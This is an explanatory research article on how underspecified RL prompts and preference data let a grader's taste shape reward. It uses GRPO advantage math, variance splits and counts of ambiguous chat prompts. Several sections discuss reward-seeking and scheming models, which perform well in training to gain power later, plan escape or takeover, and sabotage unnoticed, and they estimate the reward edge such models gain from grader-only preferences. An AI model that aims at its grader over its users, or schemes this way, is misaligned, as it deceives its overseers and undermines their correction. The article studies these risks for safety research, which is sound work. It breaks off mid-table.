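# How Much Ambiguity Realistic RL Training Prompts and Preference Datasets Contain

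## Why unclear training tasks matter for what a model learns

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model by trial and error. A language model, the program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes an answer to a prompt. A grader gives the answer a score, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. The grader can be a person, a second model, a set of tests, or a language model working from a list of criteria. Developers use RL to train models for conversation, programming, and longer tasks that the model carries out on its own as an agent.

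Many prompts don't specify what a good answer would be. A user who asks for a short summary, for example, hasn't said whether that means one sentence or five. The grader still has to give a score, so the score reflects the grader's own standard. AI safety researchers disagree about whether training favors models that try to do what the user wants or models that try to get a high score. How often this ambiguity occurs in realistic training data, and how much reward depends on it, is relevant to that disagreement.

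### How graders work

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the three-step recipe that OpenAI established with its InstructGPT model in 2022. Developers first train a model that can only continue text on examples of questions with good answers. They then collect human judgments of the model's answers and use them to train a reward model, which predicts what people prefer. Finally, the model generates several answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and RL shifts the model toward the higher-scoring ones.

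The human judgments form a preference dataset. In the simple form that *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes, each entry holds a prompt, two answers generated by a model, and an annotator's choice between them. The reward model has to turn these choices into a single number for any answer. Developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry formula, which links the rewards r of answers A and B to the chance that a person prefers A:

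P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A and B have equal rewards, the predicted split is even. If A's reward is one point higher, the prediction is that 73% of people will choose A, and if it is two points higher, 88%. Training adjusts the rewards so that these predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) points out that when several people have judged the same pair, developers usually keep only the majority choice. A three-to-two vote is then recorded the same way as a five-to-none vote.

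Developers use human judges because nobody can write down a rule for many of the qualities they want. Lambert contrasts asking who is president of the United States, which has a right answer, with asking for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. People can say which of two such poems they like better, though they could not have defined a good one in advance.

For code and mathematics, developers can often replace the judge with a program that compares the final answer with a known solution or runs the model's code against tests the model can't see. But these tests require particular function names and output formats, which the prompt may not mention. Rubrics are less mechanical than tests but more explicit than human taste. A rubric is a written list of criteria, such as "advises the patient to see a doctor", and a language model checks an answer against each one. The result depends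 on which criteria the rubric's writer chose and how the language model interprets them.

With any of these graders, RL depends on differences between answers. In one widely used family of algorithms, the model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and training strengthens each answer according to how far its score is above the group's average. Suppose four programs all solve a task, and a grader that gives higher scores for brief comments scores them 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5. The average is 0.7, and the scores differ only because of the comments, so the model learns only about comments from that prompt.

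### Four causes of a disputed grade

An underspecified prompt leaves open something that the quality of the answer depends on. Zhang and colleagues found one in HelpSteer2, a preference dataset from the chip maker NVIDIA: "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program). One answer described the server in the first person as robust and scalable. The other displayed the server's command prompt and asked what came next. Both readings are sensible, and one more sentence from the user would have made clear which was wanted.

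A faulty grader gives a wrong grade on a clear task. Suppose a prompt asks for a function that recognizes leap years, and the hidden test expects "no" for 2000, which was a leap year. Every correct program will fail until someone fixes the test.

A careless annotator also gives wrong grades on clear tasks, but the errors are inconsistent. Zhang and colleagues reproduce an answer that recommends the sieve of Eratosthenes, a method for finding prime numbers, for a different problem in number theory. An annotator in a hurry might prefer that answer one day and reject it the next. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) classifies such variation as noise and attributes it to inattention, unclear guidelines and mistakes.

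People can read two answers carefully and still disagree about which is better because their tastes differ. When two models were asked whether gold or silver makes the better gift necklace, one wrote 356 words and the other 53, and annotators disagreed about which answer was better. Neither side made a mistake. *Maximizing Signal* treats disagreement that comes from people's own beliefs and experience as information worth keeping.

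These causes are hard to separate. The necklace question, for example, is itself a little underspecified, because the user didn't say how long the answer should be. *Diverging Preferences* reports a test in which three of its researchers labeled the causes of 50 new disagreements from each of two datasets, using their own scheme of ten categories. Even though they had devised the categories themselves, they agreed only moderately on the exact set of causes, with Cohen's kappas of 0.59 and 0.58, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

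For training, the more useful distinction is between variation that recurs and variation that does not. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of annotator disagreement, separates systematic from random variation on the ground that only systematic variation gives a model a structure to learn. Carelessness is largely random. It slows learning but does not reliably reward any particular strategy. Broken tests, a grader's fixed reading of an ambiguous request, and a steady preference for long answers all recur. Developers can repair broken tests, but the fixed reading and the preference for length would remain even if every test in the training set were correct.

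### How a reward-seeker could earn more without cheating

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) define a reward-seeker as a model that forms a picture of its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. They distinguish this from reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the grading. A model can hack out of habit without considering the grader, for instance by always marking difficult tests to be skipped, and a reward-seeker may never hack.

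Mallen and Shlegeris, of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, have proposed a "behavioral selection model" to explain which motivations training favors. In their account, a motivation gains influence over a model's behavior to the extent that training selects for the behavior it produces, and in RL this selection depends mainly on reward. "Motivation" here means a pattern that helps predict what the model will do. The term implies nothing about the model's inner life. For example, if a programming agent's reward is the number of tests passed plus a reward model's score, an agent that cares only about correct code will earn less than one that also tries to raise the reward model's score.

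Several different motivations can earn close to the maximum reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes three: seeking reward or something very near it, performing well in order to gain power later, and a collection of narrow habits that together happen to score well. High reward makes a motivation more likely to develop but doesn't guarantee it, because the outcome also depends on what the model's earlier training made likely and on which behaviors it ever tries.

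If developers closed every loophole, the honest model might seem to catch up with the reward-seeker. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether models might perform well in training in order to gain power later, Carlsmith uses "specified goal" to mean the thing that training rewards. In the section *On “slack” in training*, Carlsmith observes that a model pursuing this goal earns maximum reward by definition, so it would tie with the reward-seeker.

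Aiming at the user's intent earns the most reward only if the grader rewards exactly what the user wants. Suppose a user requests a function that returns the most common word in a text, but doesn't say what to do when two words are equally common. The hidden tests include such a case and require the word that comes first alphabetically. A model that aims at the user's intent has no reason to prefer alphabetical order to, say, order of appearance, so it will sometimes fail the test. A model that has learned how this kind of test author usually breaks ties will fail less often. It will therefore earn more reward, without cheating or giving the user grounds for complaint.

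Whether a small lead like this matters depends on what Carlsmith calls slack, meaning how much room training leaves for behavior that earns less than the maximum reward. He compares low slack to a financial firm that fires anyone who falls behind on profits, and high slack to a firm where employees can take it easy as long as they occasionally bring in some money. The less slack there is, the stronger the reason to expect training to remove a motivation that forgoes reward. Carlsmith concedes that slack is hard to define precisely and that the concept might mislead.

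Carlsmith guessed in 2023 that RL leaves more slack than pretraining, and that developers could reduce slack by training longer and on more data. Developers have since moved in that direction. Lambert describes RL as a growing share of the computation behind frontier models and puts single experimental runs in 2026 at 10,000 to 100,000 hours of processor time. If Carlsmith is right about the effect of longer training, small differences in reward now have more influence on what a model learns than they did in 2023.

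However, training pressure alone cannot separate two goals that always earn the same reward. In Carlsmith's example, a model is rewarded for collecting gold coins in a world where the only gold things are coins. A model that wants coins and a model that wants anything gold will get the same score, however strong the pressure. Similarly, when a prompt fully settles what the user wants and the grader is sound, serving the user and pleasing the grader lead to the same answer. Training can distinguish these two motivations only on prompts that leave the grader a choice.

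### What a helpful model can work out for itself

A helpful model also tries to guess what people want. If every function in a user's project has a lowercase name with underscores, a careful assistant will name the next one the same way and satisfy a test that expects this. The naming style is an inferable preference, because a reader could work it out from the prompt and its context. A model can meet a grader-only preference, such as the alphabetical tie-break, only by luck or by knowing about the grader. The reward-seeker has an advantage only on grader-only preferences, and only where it has some way of knowing them.

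In practice, it is hard to tell from behavior whether a model is responding to what its grader rewards or to what the user or developer wants. Suppose a model comes to believe that its grader rewards one style of Python loop over another, and starts to write in that style. It may be serving the grader, or it may have concluded that the user wants that style too and be serving the user. Højmark and colleagues ran into this problem when designing their experiments, so they set the grader's supposed preference against that of the user or the developer, which forced the model to side with one of them. Late checkpoints from one RL run often sided with the grader.

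Training could also produce a model that tries to be helpful but is mistaken about what users want. Redwood Research describes an AI that sees itself as an assistant following instructions as intended, but has learned from training that users want whatever earns reward. It would behave much like a reward-seeker during training, but might behave better elsewhere if somebody could convince it that the user wanted something else.

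When a grader always favors short answers, any model will drift toward short answers, whatever its motivation, because training strengthens them directly. A grader preference that holds across all tasks should therefore give a reward-seeking model only a temporary advantage. Its lasting advantage comes from preferences that change from one task or grader to the next, where a fixed habit fails and an accurate guess about the grader earns reward.

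*Physics of RL* presents a toy mathematical model of a version of this contest, in which reasoning about reward (reward-seeking) competes with local skill, meaning ways of doing well on a task without thinking about the grader. On a single task, reward-seeking wins if it starts with a higher success rate and local skill improves too slowly to catch up, or if the two start level and reward-seeking improves much faster. Adding more varied tasks helps reward-seeking further if it has an advantage on average and carries over to new tasks at least as well as local skill does. The model assumes that advantage, so it cannot show that real training tasks provide one. It also assumes that practicing a task without thinking about reward does not improve performance when the trained model does think about reward, which the paper's author considers unrealistic.

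### What scheming costs, and how large the edge is

A schemer performs well in training to gain influence later for its own goals. During training it pursues reward, so it can exploit grader-only preferences just as a reward-seeker can. But it has to do extra thinking, which Carlsmith says includes reasoning from a distant goal to the decision to do well in training, and repeatedly checking whether it is time to escape or take over. A schemer that also sabotages work in the meantime must make sure nobody notices.

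He offers a rough figure for the first item alone. If a model can perform at most 10,000 sequential steps of computation for each input, and deciding to play along takes at least ten of them, scheming uses about 0.1% of the computation that could have gone into earning reward. He calls the estimate hazy. A model with some form of memory might not need to make the decision afresh each time, and a difference this small could matter far less than incidental factors such as how much written reasoning the developers allow. Redwood Research adds that a model may lose reasoning that training never requires, which would turn a schemer into a model that simply seeks reward.

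Grader-only preferences can determine whether a helpful model or a schemer gets more reward. Without them, a helpful model could get as much reward as the reward-seeker and more than the schemer, which loses some reward to its extra reasoning. If grader-only preferences are worth more reward than the schemer loses this way, the schemer gets more than the helpful model. Carlsmith's 0.1% is a share of computation and can't simply be converted into a share of reward, but it suggests that even a small reward from these preferences may be enough to put the schemer ahead.

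The size of the edge is an empirical matter, and a simple product shows what one would have to measure. Let u be the share of prompts that leave open something the grader cares about, d the reward lost by choosing differently from the grader, p the chance that a helpful model makes the grader's choice, and q the same chance for a reward-seeker. The average edge per prompt is then

edge = u × d × (q − p)

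With invented values of 30% for u, half the full reward for d, 70% for p and 80% for q, the edge is 1.5% of the full reward. The edge falls to zero if the context reveals every preference, since p then equals q. It also falls to zero if the grader's choices are so arbitrary that a reward-seeker cannot predict them either. The taste share is the fraction of the variance in reward among answers to the same prompt that follows the grader's taste once correctness is accounted for. It reflects how much reward is at stake, which u and d describe, so it can be high even when the edge is zero because careful readers can infer what the grader likes.

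## Splitting reward variance into correctness, taste and noise

The taste share is the fraction of the variance in scores that comes from taste, where variance is the average squared distance of scores from their mean. Measuring it requires choosing which scores to compare and how to divide their variance among correctness, taste and noise. The relevant scores are those of different answers to the same prompt, because a widely used family of training methods learns only by comparing such scores.

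### Why only differences within a prompt count

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the best-known of these methods, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, then divides by the group's standard deviation (the square root of the variance). The result is the answer's advantage, and training makes answers with a negative advantage less likely. The original training run used groups of 64 answers.

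Subtracting the average removes whatever affects all the answers equally. If a grader added 0.3 to every score in a group, the advantages would stay the same. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that, for right-or-wrong rewards, the size of the update from a prompt scales with the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With eight attempts, that standard deviation is 0.5 when half succeed, 0.33 when one succeeds, and zero when all succeed or all fail. A model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt scores the same, and developers often remove such prompts.

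Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, define reward variance for any kind of score. If y and y′ are two answers that the model writes independently to the same prompt, and r is the reward, then

Var(r) = E[(r(y) − E[r])²] = ½ E[(r(y) − r(y′))²]

where E stands for the average. Reward variance is thus half the average squared gap between two answers. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the reward by a set amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of this variance, averaged over prompts. A reward model that ranks every pair of answers correctly can still train a model very slowly if it gives them all nearly the same score. They also prove that one reward model can separate the answers of one language model well and those of another hardly at all. A taste share therefore belongs to a particular combination of prompt,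 grader and model, and it can change during training.

### Dividing the variance

Let c record whether an answer is correct. The law of total variance, a standard result in probability theory, divides the reward variance into two parts:

Var(r) = Var(E[r | c]) + E[Var(r | c)]

Here E[r | c] is the average reward of answers that are equally correct. The first term, the correctness term, is large when correct answers earn much more on average than incorrect ones. The second term, the remainder, is the variance among equally correct answers. It contains both the grader's taste and label noise, so dividing it by the total variance gives an upper limit on taste's share.

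To separate taste from noise, a researcher has to grade the same answer more than once. Because the answer y determines whether c is true, the remainder divides again:

E[Var(r | c)] = E[Var(E[r | y] | c)] + E[Var(r | y)]

The taste term, E[Var(E[r | y] | c)], measures how much equally correct answers differ in their average score over many gradings. The noise term, E[Var(r | y)], measures how much the score of a single answer varies from one grading to the next.

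The result depends on how finely c records correctness. If a grader gives partial credit for each test a program passes, but c only separates fully correct programs from all others, the difference between a nearly correct program and a mostly wrong one stays in the remainder and looks like taste. A broken test causes a similar problem because it rejects the same correct programs every time. Repeated grading won't reveal the error, so someone has to read the test to find it.

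### An example with an unstated function name

Suppose a coding task asks for a function that removes duplicates from a list. The hidden tests call the function by a name that the prompt omits, a fault auditors have found in real tasks. A model makes eight attempts. Six remove duplicates correctly, and two of those six happen to use the required name.

| Attempts | Correct program | Required name | Reward | Advantage |
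|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes | Yes | 1 | +1.73 |
| 4 | Yes | No | 0 | −0.58 |
| 2 | No | Either | 0 | −0.58 |

Six of the eight programs are correct, but only two of those pass the tests and receive a reward of 1, while the rest receive 0. The average reward is therefore 0.25, and the variance is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. Correct programs average 1/3 and incorrect ones 0, so correctness contributes 0.75 × 0.25 × (1/3)² = 0.0208, or 11% of the variance. The reward variance among correct programs is 1/3 × 2/3 = 0.2222. Since they make up three quarters of the sample, the function name contributes 0.75 × 0.2222 = 0.1667, or the other 89%. Training also pushes the model away from the four correct programs that fail the tests as strongly as from the two incorrect ones.

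If the prompt had stated the name, six of the eight attempts would have passed. The variance would again have been 0.1875, but all of it would have come from differences in correctness. The total variance alone therefore does not show how much of it comes from taste.

The share also changes with the model's ability. Let s be the chance that a program is correct and g the chance that a correct program has the required name. In this kind of task the taste share works out as

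taste share = (1 − g) / (1 − s × g)

With g at one third, the taste share is 73% when a quarter of the programs are correct, 89% when three quarters are, and 100% when all of them are. As a model gets better at programming, fewer of its programs are wrong, so the name accounts for more of the remaining variance in reward. But the share falls if the model learns the name. It is 31% when three quarters of the programs are correct and 90% of those have the right name. A low taste share late in training may mean that taste had little effect on the grades to begin with, or that the model has already learned the grader's taste.

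In this example, all of the remaining variance is taste, because rerunning the tests would give the same results. The variance is the same whether the name was an inferable preference or a grader-only one, so the calculation doesn't distinguish between them.

### Small preferences and noisy graders

Even a very slight preference in a grader can have a large effect on training, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. In the earlier example, four correct programs that differ only in their comments score 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5, which gives them advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Scores of 0.71, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.69 would produce the same advantages. When every answer in a group is correct, the whole update comes from the grader's preferences, however small, or from noise.

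*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each noisy score as an answer's true quality plus random error. If the answers are nearly equal in quality, the division magnifies the error. In the paper's experiment, which trained a Llama model against a reward model, removing the division raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instruction-following with a language model as judge, from 48.7% to 52.6%. In mathematics, where the rewards were right-or-wrong and free of noise, the division made little difference. *RAGEN-2* (2026) supports this with a proof that, under GRPO, the smallest possible error in a noisy prompt's update is inversely proportional to the prompt's reward variance. Some developers use a variant called Dr. GRPO, which leaves out the division, so that small differences in score stay small.

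The noise a grader adds is easy to measure when the grader is a language model. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare the same two answers 50 times on each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on that task. The noise was concentrated in a minority of tasks. The median rate was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but the rate reached 56% on one reasoning task. A rate above 50% was possible because the judges could also declare a tie.

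These figures probably overstate the noise in ordinary grading. Yagubyan used two old models as judges and chose pairs of answers that were almost equal in quality. The order of the answers was also shuffled, so a judge's habit of favoring the first one may have added to the noise. Repeating each comparison is still useful for measuring taste, because a majority vote over 11 trials matched the verdict from all 50 with 95% probability on average. A researcher can therefore average out much of the noise and examine the preferences that remain.

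### Converting agreement into variance

Preference datasets rarely contain repeated gradings or a separate record of which answers were correct. Researchers more often report an agreement rate, which is how often two annotators choose the same answer. This rate can be converted into a share of variance, but that share is different from the taste share.

Suppose annotators see two answers side by side in random order, so that the left one wins half the time across the dataset. If a choice of the left answer counts as 1 and a choice of the right answer as 0, these labels have a variance of 0.25. For one pair, let p be the share of annotators who prefer the left answer. The variance among annotators is p(1 − p), and two of them disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). The variance within pairs is therefore half the disagreement rate. If a is the agreement rate across all pairs, this comes to (1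 − a)/2, and dividing by 0.25 gives

share of label variance due to disagreement = 2(1 − a)

Cohen's kappa gives the same result. Two people who choose at random agree half the time here, so kappa is (a − 0.5)/0.5, or 2a − 1, and 1 − kappa is 2(1 − a). At 73% agreement, a typical rate for preference data, kappa is 0.46, so inconsistency and differences between annotators account for 54% of the label variance.

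The agreement rate is an average, so very different datasets can have the same rate. A rate of 73% could come from a dataset in which every pair splits people about 84 to 16, since 0.84² + 0.16² is about 0.73. It could also come from one in which annotators are unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly divided on the rest, since two annotators would agree on all of the first group and half of the second (46% + 27%). *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) assigns each pair of answers its own probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the second one. This distinguishes an even split from a clear but incomplete preference, such as 80 to 20, and from certainty.

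The difference matters for judging reward models, because disagreement limits how well anyone can predict an individual annotator's choice. Always predicting the majority's preference is the best strategy, and it succeeds 84% of the time if every pair splits 84 to 16. If 46% of pairs are unanimous and the rest are coin flips, it succeeds 73% of the time. These are the extremes for datasets with 73% agreement, and any other mixture of splits has a ceiling between them. So if a reward model predicts 73% of choices correctly, the agreement rate alone is not enough to tell whether the model is at the ceiling or as much as 11 percentage points below it.

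*TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch et al., 2026) estimates a ceiling of this kind for graphic design. Two panels of five professional designers ranked images from four AI image generators on criteria such as typography and color harmony. A small model trained on their choices reached 61.1% accuracy, against a ceiling of 74.1% for a single designer. The model covered nearly half the distance from random guessing to that ceiling, but only about a fifth of the distance to 100%.

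### Stable disagreement and inconsistency

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that a single forced choice from each annotator is not enough to determine why annotators split on a pair. An even split could mean that every annotator chose at random, that two equal camps hold firm and opposite preferences, or that nobody has a preference and the interface made them pick an answer anyway. All three produce the same data, so no statistical method can distinguish them from that data alone.

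Asking the same annotators twice helps. If annotators have stable preferences, they will disagree with themselves less often than they disagree with one another. Saravanan and colleagues show that

D_different − D_same = τ / 2

where D_different is the rate at which two annotators disagree, D_same is the rate at which one annotator gives two different verdicts, and τ is the variance that comes from stable differences between annotators. They code the two choices as +1 and −1, so the labels in a balanced dataset have a total variance of 1 and τ can be read directly as a share.

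At 73% agreement, two different annotators disagree on 27% of pairs (D_different). Suppose that annotators who see the same pair again reverse themselves 15% of the time, an invented figure. The 12-point difference between these rates means that stable differences between annotators account for 24% of the label variance. Inconsistency accounts for another 30%, bringing the total to 54%, and the remaining 46% is preference that annotators share. The 54% would be entirely stable differences if annotators never reversed themselves, and entirely inconsistency if they did so 27% of the time.

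The proof assumes that the second verdict is independent of the first, given the annotator's preference. An annotator who remembers the first verdict and repeats it for consistency would make disagreement look more stable than it is. Saravanan and colleagues tested their results only on artificial data, where this cannot happen. They also show that repeated questions don't reveal how many people have no preference. Measuring that requires an interface that lets annotators decline to choose.

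### Why disagreement does not measure the taste share

Part of the 46% that annotators share in this example may be correctness, since most people will reject a wrong answer. The rest is taste that the annotators have in common. Because shared taste also produces agreement, high agreement is compatible with any taste share. If every annotator prefers the longer of two correct answers, they will always agree and kappa will be 1, even though the entire difference in reward between those answers comes from their length. Hidden tests normally give the same verdict when run twice on the same program, but in the example of the unstated function name they had a taste share of 89%.

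Low agreement doesn't imply a high taste share either, because a model can only gain reward from an individual annotator's taste if it can predict that taste. Suppose half of all annotators like long answers, half like short ones, and each prompt goes to a random annotator. Long and short answers will then earn the same reward on average. If one annotator graded everything, the model could learn that person's preference and satisfy it every time. It could also do this with many annotators if the prompt showed who would be grading.

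In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of choosing graders at random. They trained models to recommend films, using Reddit requests that averaged 5.3 replies. People rarely suggested the same films. On requests with several replies, 88% of the suggested titles were each named by only one person. An existing method, Rank-GRPO, picks one of these people for each training example and rewards the model for listing titles that person named. The choice of person accounted for 85% of the variance in advantages. In similar datasets, the figure was 66% for books and 79% for music.

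Within a group of answers, every list is scored against the same person's titles, so differences in reward reflect that person's taste. The next example may use someone else's titles, and the model isn't told whose, so over many examples individual tastes act as noise. Li and colleagues prove that averaging the reward over everyone who replied leaves the expected update unchanged, provided the algorithm doesn't rescale the rewards in each group. The model was therefore already learning what respondents as a whole tend to recommend, but more slowly than necessary. When they rewarded any title that at least one person had named, training matched the single-person method's 2,000-step performance in 25% to 53% of the steps.

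A reward model is a single fixed grader trained on the judgments of a changing group of annotators, and its preferences need not match the group's average. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) asked three people to estimate how ten others would split between the two answers in each of 150 pairs. A popular reward model's scores correlated with these estimates at 0.80 on prompts with a single correct answer, but at only 0.57 on prompts with several correct answers. The sample is small and the reward model is old, but the correlation was lower where correctness leaves the most room for taste.

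A reward model of this kind also gives the same answer the same score every time. Even if annotators were divided or inconsistent about two correct answers, once the reward model scores one of them higher, the difference is stable, and a model in training can learn to exploit it. A reward model can therefore have a strong taste and no random noise even when agreement among the annotators was low.

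## Chat prompts labelled for missing information

A grader's taste affects reward only when the prompt leaves room for it. To estimate how often prompts do, several research teams have labeled which real user messages to chatbots leave out information. Their estimates range from about 2% to about 76%, mostly because the teams counted different things as missing.

### Five labels for 3,580 prompts

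Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) give the most detailed count in *Contextualized Evaluations*. They sampled 3,580 prompts from five datasets used to compare language models: 2,500 from Chatbot Arena, 645 from AlpacaEval, 300 from ExpertQA, 78 from KIWI and 57 from MTBench. Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, is a website where visitors question two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The researchers developed a set of categories, revising them as they read prompts. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then gave each prompt one or more of five labels.

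| Label | Meaning | Example | Share of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | Many detailed answers are possible | "Can you summarize recent work on mRNAs?" | 76.17% |
| Closed-ended | Calls for a specific, concise answer | "What is the capital of France?" | 27.46% |
| Subjective | The answer depends on opinions or values | "Who is the greatest philosopher from the 20th century?" | 18.69% |
| Incomplete | Essential information is missing | "What is the best team in the league?" | 18.27% |
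| Ambiguous | The words have more than one meaning | "What is a transformer?" | 1.87% |

The shares add up to 142% because the labels overlap. For example, the question about the best team is both incomplete and subjective. An ambiguous prompt, unlike an incomplete one, gives enough information, but its words can be read in two ways. "Transformer" can mean an electrical device or a type of neural network. The ambiguous and incomplete labels together cover between 18% and 20% of the prompts, depending on how often they overlap.

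Malaviya and colleagues also had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro label the same prompts on a broader question, whether it would help to know more about the user or the user's purpose. All three models labelled 1,881 prompts, or 53%, as needing this context. The standard was low, since one worked example in the instructions counted "How do antibiotics work against bacteria?" as needing context because a good explanation depends on how much biology the user knows. But the 53% excludes every prompt that even one model labelled as not needing context.

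### Counts from other conversations

In an earlier study, *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024) sampled 600 English prompts of at least three words from OpenAssistant, an open dataset of conversations for training chatbots. They had a language model sort the prompts into three classes. A prompt was critically underspecified if it left out important factors and was difficult to answer well without them, and slightly underspecified if the missing factors were less important and a good answer was still possible. More than 23% of the prompts were critically underspecified. One user asked for places to park near 72nd Street without naming the city, and another asked why a friend had stopped talking to them.

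More recent counts mostly use WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for releasing their chats. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) selected 37,426 short English prompts and had GPT-4o separate those with one best answer from those with many valid ones. It classed 26,070 (70%) as open-ended and 8,817 (24%) as closed-ended. Most of the rest were greetings, questions about the model itself, or gibberish. GPT-4o also rewrote unclear prompts, so we can't tell from the dataset how many were originally ambiguous. A category called "ambiguous everyday questions" covers 2.6% of the open-ended prompts.

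*On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) distinguishes whether a prompt has more than one valid answer from whether it is underspecified, meaning that nobody could give a concrete answer without guessing the user's intent. The word "open-ended" covers both properties. "Write a poem about AI" has endless valid answers but leaves out nothing essential, while "Which continent is the most diverse?" has at most a handful of answers but doesn't specify the kind of diversity. GPT-4o labeled 500 WildChat questions, classifying about 75% as having more than one valid answer and more than 75% as underspecified.

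That second figure is more than three times the share Herlihy and colleagues found for critical omissions. Part of the gap probably comes from how the prompts were selected. Kirsten and colleagues kept only questions of 15 to 100 characters that ended in a question mark, which excludes anyone who explained their situation in a paragraph. Their definition is also wider, since it has no separate class for omissions that hardly matter.

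Usage data from AI companies can show which details people leave out. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4 to check 9,830 Claude.ai conversations from one week in January 2026 for a list of user behaviors. Users specified a format in 30% of the conversations, a tone or style in 22.7%, and an audience in 17.6%. They clarified their goal before asking for help in 51.1%. The sample contains only conversations with several exchanges, and a detail counted wherever in the conversation it appeared, so the rates for opening messages alone can't be higher and are probably lower. Many tasks don't need a stated tone or audience. But when a user leaves the format and style open, a grader that prefers certain formats or styles will still apply those preferences.

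How users respond to an answer also indicates how often requests go wrong. Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, looked at WildChat users with more than one conversation. In 10.7% of sessions, the user began by correcting or rephrasing a request from the previous half hour. This figure includes clear requests that the model handled badly, which would make it too high as a measure of missing information, but it leaves out users who accept an answer to the wrong question. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had Claude Opus 4.6 examine 100,000 WildChat conversations and found that users gave no overt sign of a problem in 79% of the failed conversations. One common type of failure was a plausible answer to something other than what the user meant to ask.

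### Which definition matters for reward

Malaviya and colleagues found that, in the same set of chat prompts, about 2% are ambiguous, 18% lack essential information, 53% would benefit from context, and 76% are open-ended. The share of prompts counted as unclear therefore depends heavily on the definition, and estimates of 2% and three quarters could both be right.

None of these labels takes the grader into account. For reward, the relevant test is whether the grader scores equally correct answers differently, and the narrow labels miss many prompts where it does. "Write a metaphor about time", from Jiang and colleagues' data, is neither ambiguous nor incomplete, yet a reward model will normally score an answer that compares time to a river differently from one that compares it to a weaver.

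The open-ended label comes closer to identifying prompts that leave room for taste, but it can be wrong in both directions. If a grader only checks whether an essay stays under 100 words, taste doesn't affect the score, however open the topic. Asking for the capital of France is closed-ended, but a grader that favors full sentences may score "Paris" below a short paragraph about Paris. For a reward model trained on human preferences, 76% is a reasonable rough estimate of how many of these prompts leave room for taste in the content of the answer. Taste in length and format can also affect scores on the remaining prompts.

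A reward-seeker gains only from grader-only preferences, and those that affect reward most are most likely to arise with incomplete prompts. If a grader assumes the question about the best team refers to the English Premier League, an answer about Spain's La Liga may lose most of its reward, even though nothing in the prompt indicated which league was meant. On an open-ended prompt, the wrong metaphor or layout may reduce the reward very little.

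The broad definition therefore raises the share of affected prompts (u) in the formula for the edge, but probably lowers the reward at stake on each (d). Suppose a reward-seeker guesses the grader's choice 10 percentage points more often than a helpful model does. If 18% of prompts are incomplete and a wrong guess loses half the reward, the reward-seeker's edge is 0.9% of the full reward. If 76% are open-ended and a wrong guess loses a tenth of the reward, the edge is 0.8%. The losses and the 10-point gap are invented, but the example shows that the edge need not be larger when four times as many prompts are affected.

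### What happens when graders learn more about the user

Malaviya and colleagues also tested whether missing information changes grades. For each of the 1,881 prompts that needed context, language models wrote follow-up questions with several possible answers. If a user wanted help with a first pumpkin pie, the questions might cover dietary restrictions, the number of servings and the time available. The researchers kept only the questions that all three models rated important, an average of 9.3 per prompt. GPT-4o then picked a consistent set of answers, one for each question.

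The context was invented, so 251 annotators checked it for a sample of 154 prompts. A majority of the annotators considered about 76% of the questions important and about 90% of the answer sets realistic.

Graders then compared pairs of responses under three conditions, in which the context was given to no one, only to the graders, or to both the graders and the responding models. People gave 2,700 verdicts, with three people judging each pair. Five language models also judged responses to all 1,881 prompts, but none judged its own responses. The responses came from three pairs of models, each pair adjacent in the Chatbot Arena rankings.

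Context made the graders agree with each other more often. Without it, 66–71% of human verdicts matched the majority verdict on the same pair, depending on which models were compared. This rose to 71–75% when the graders had the context and to 74–76% when the responding models had it too. Agreement among the model graders rose from 64–73% to 75–81% when the graders had the context but the responding models did not. Most increases were about 3 to 10 percentage points. All the increases for model graders were statistically significant, but only one of the six for people was.

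These percentages overstate agreement because they aren't corrected for chance. Three people choosing between two responses by coin toss would match their own majority 75% of the time on average, and five model graders would match theirs 69%. Ties lower both figures somewhat. If the people declared a tie at random a tenth of the time, their figure would drop to 69%. Without context, both groups' agreement was close to chance, partly because the models being compared were so evenly matched. With context, the model graders' agreement was clearly above chance, and the people's was only slightly above it, if at all.

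The winners changed as well. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the majority preferred each model. The remainder were ties.

| Models compared | Graders | No context | Context for graders only | Context for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
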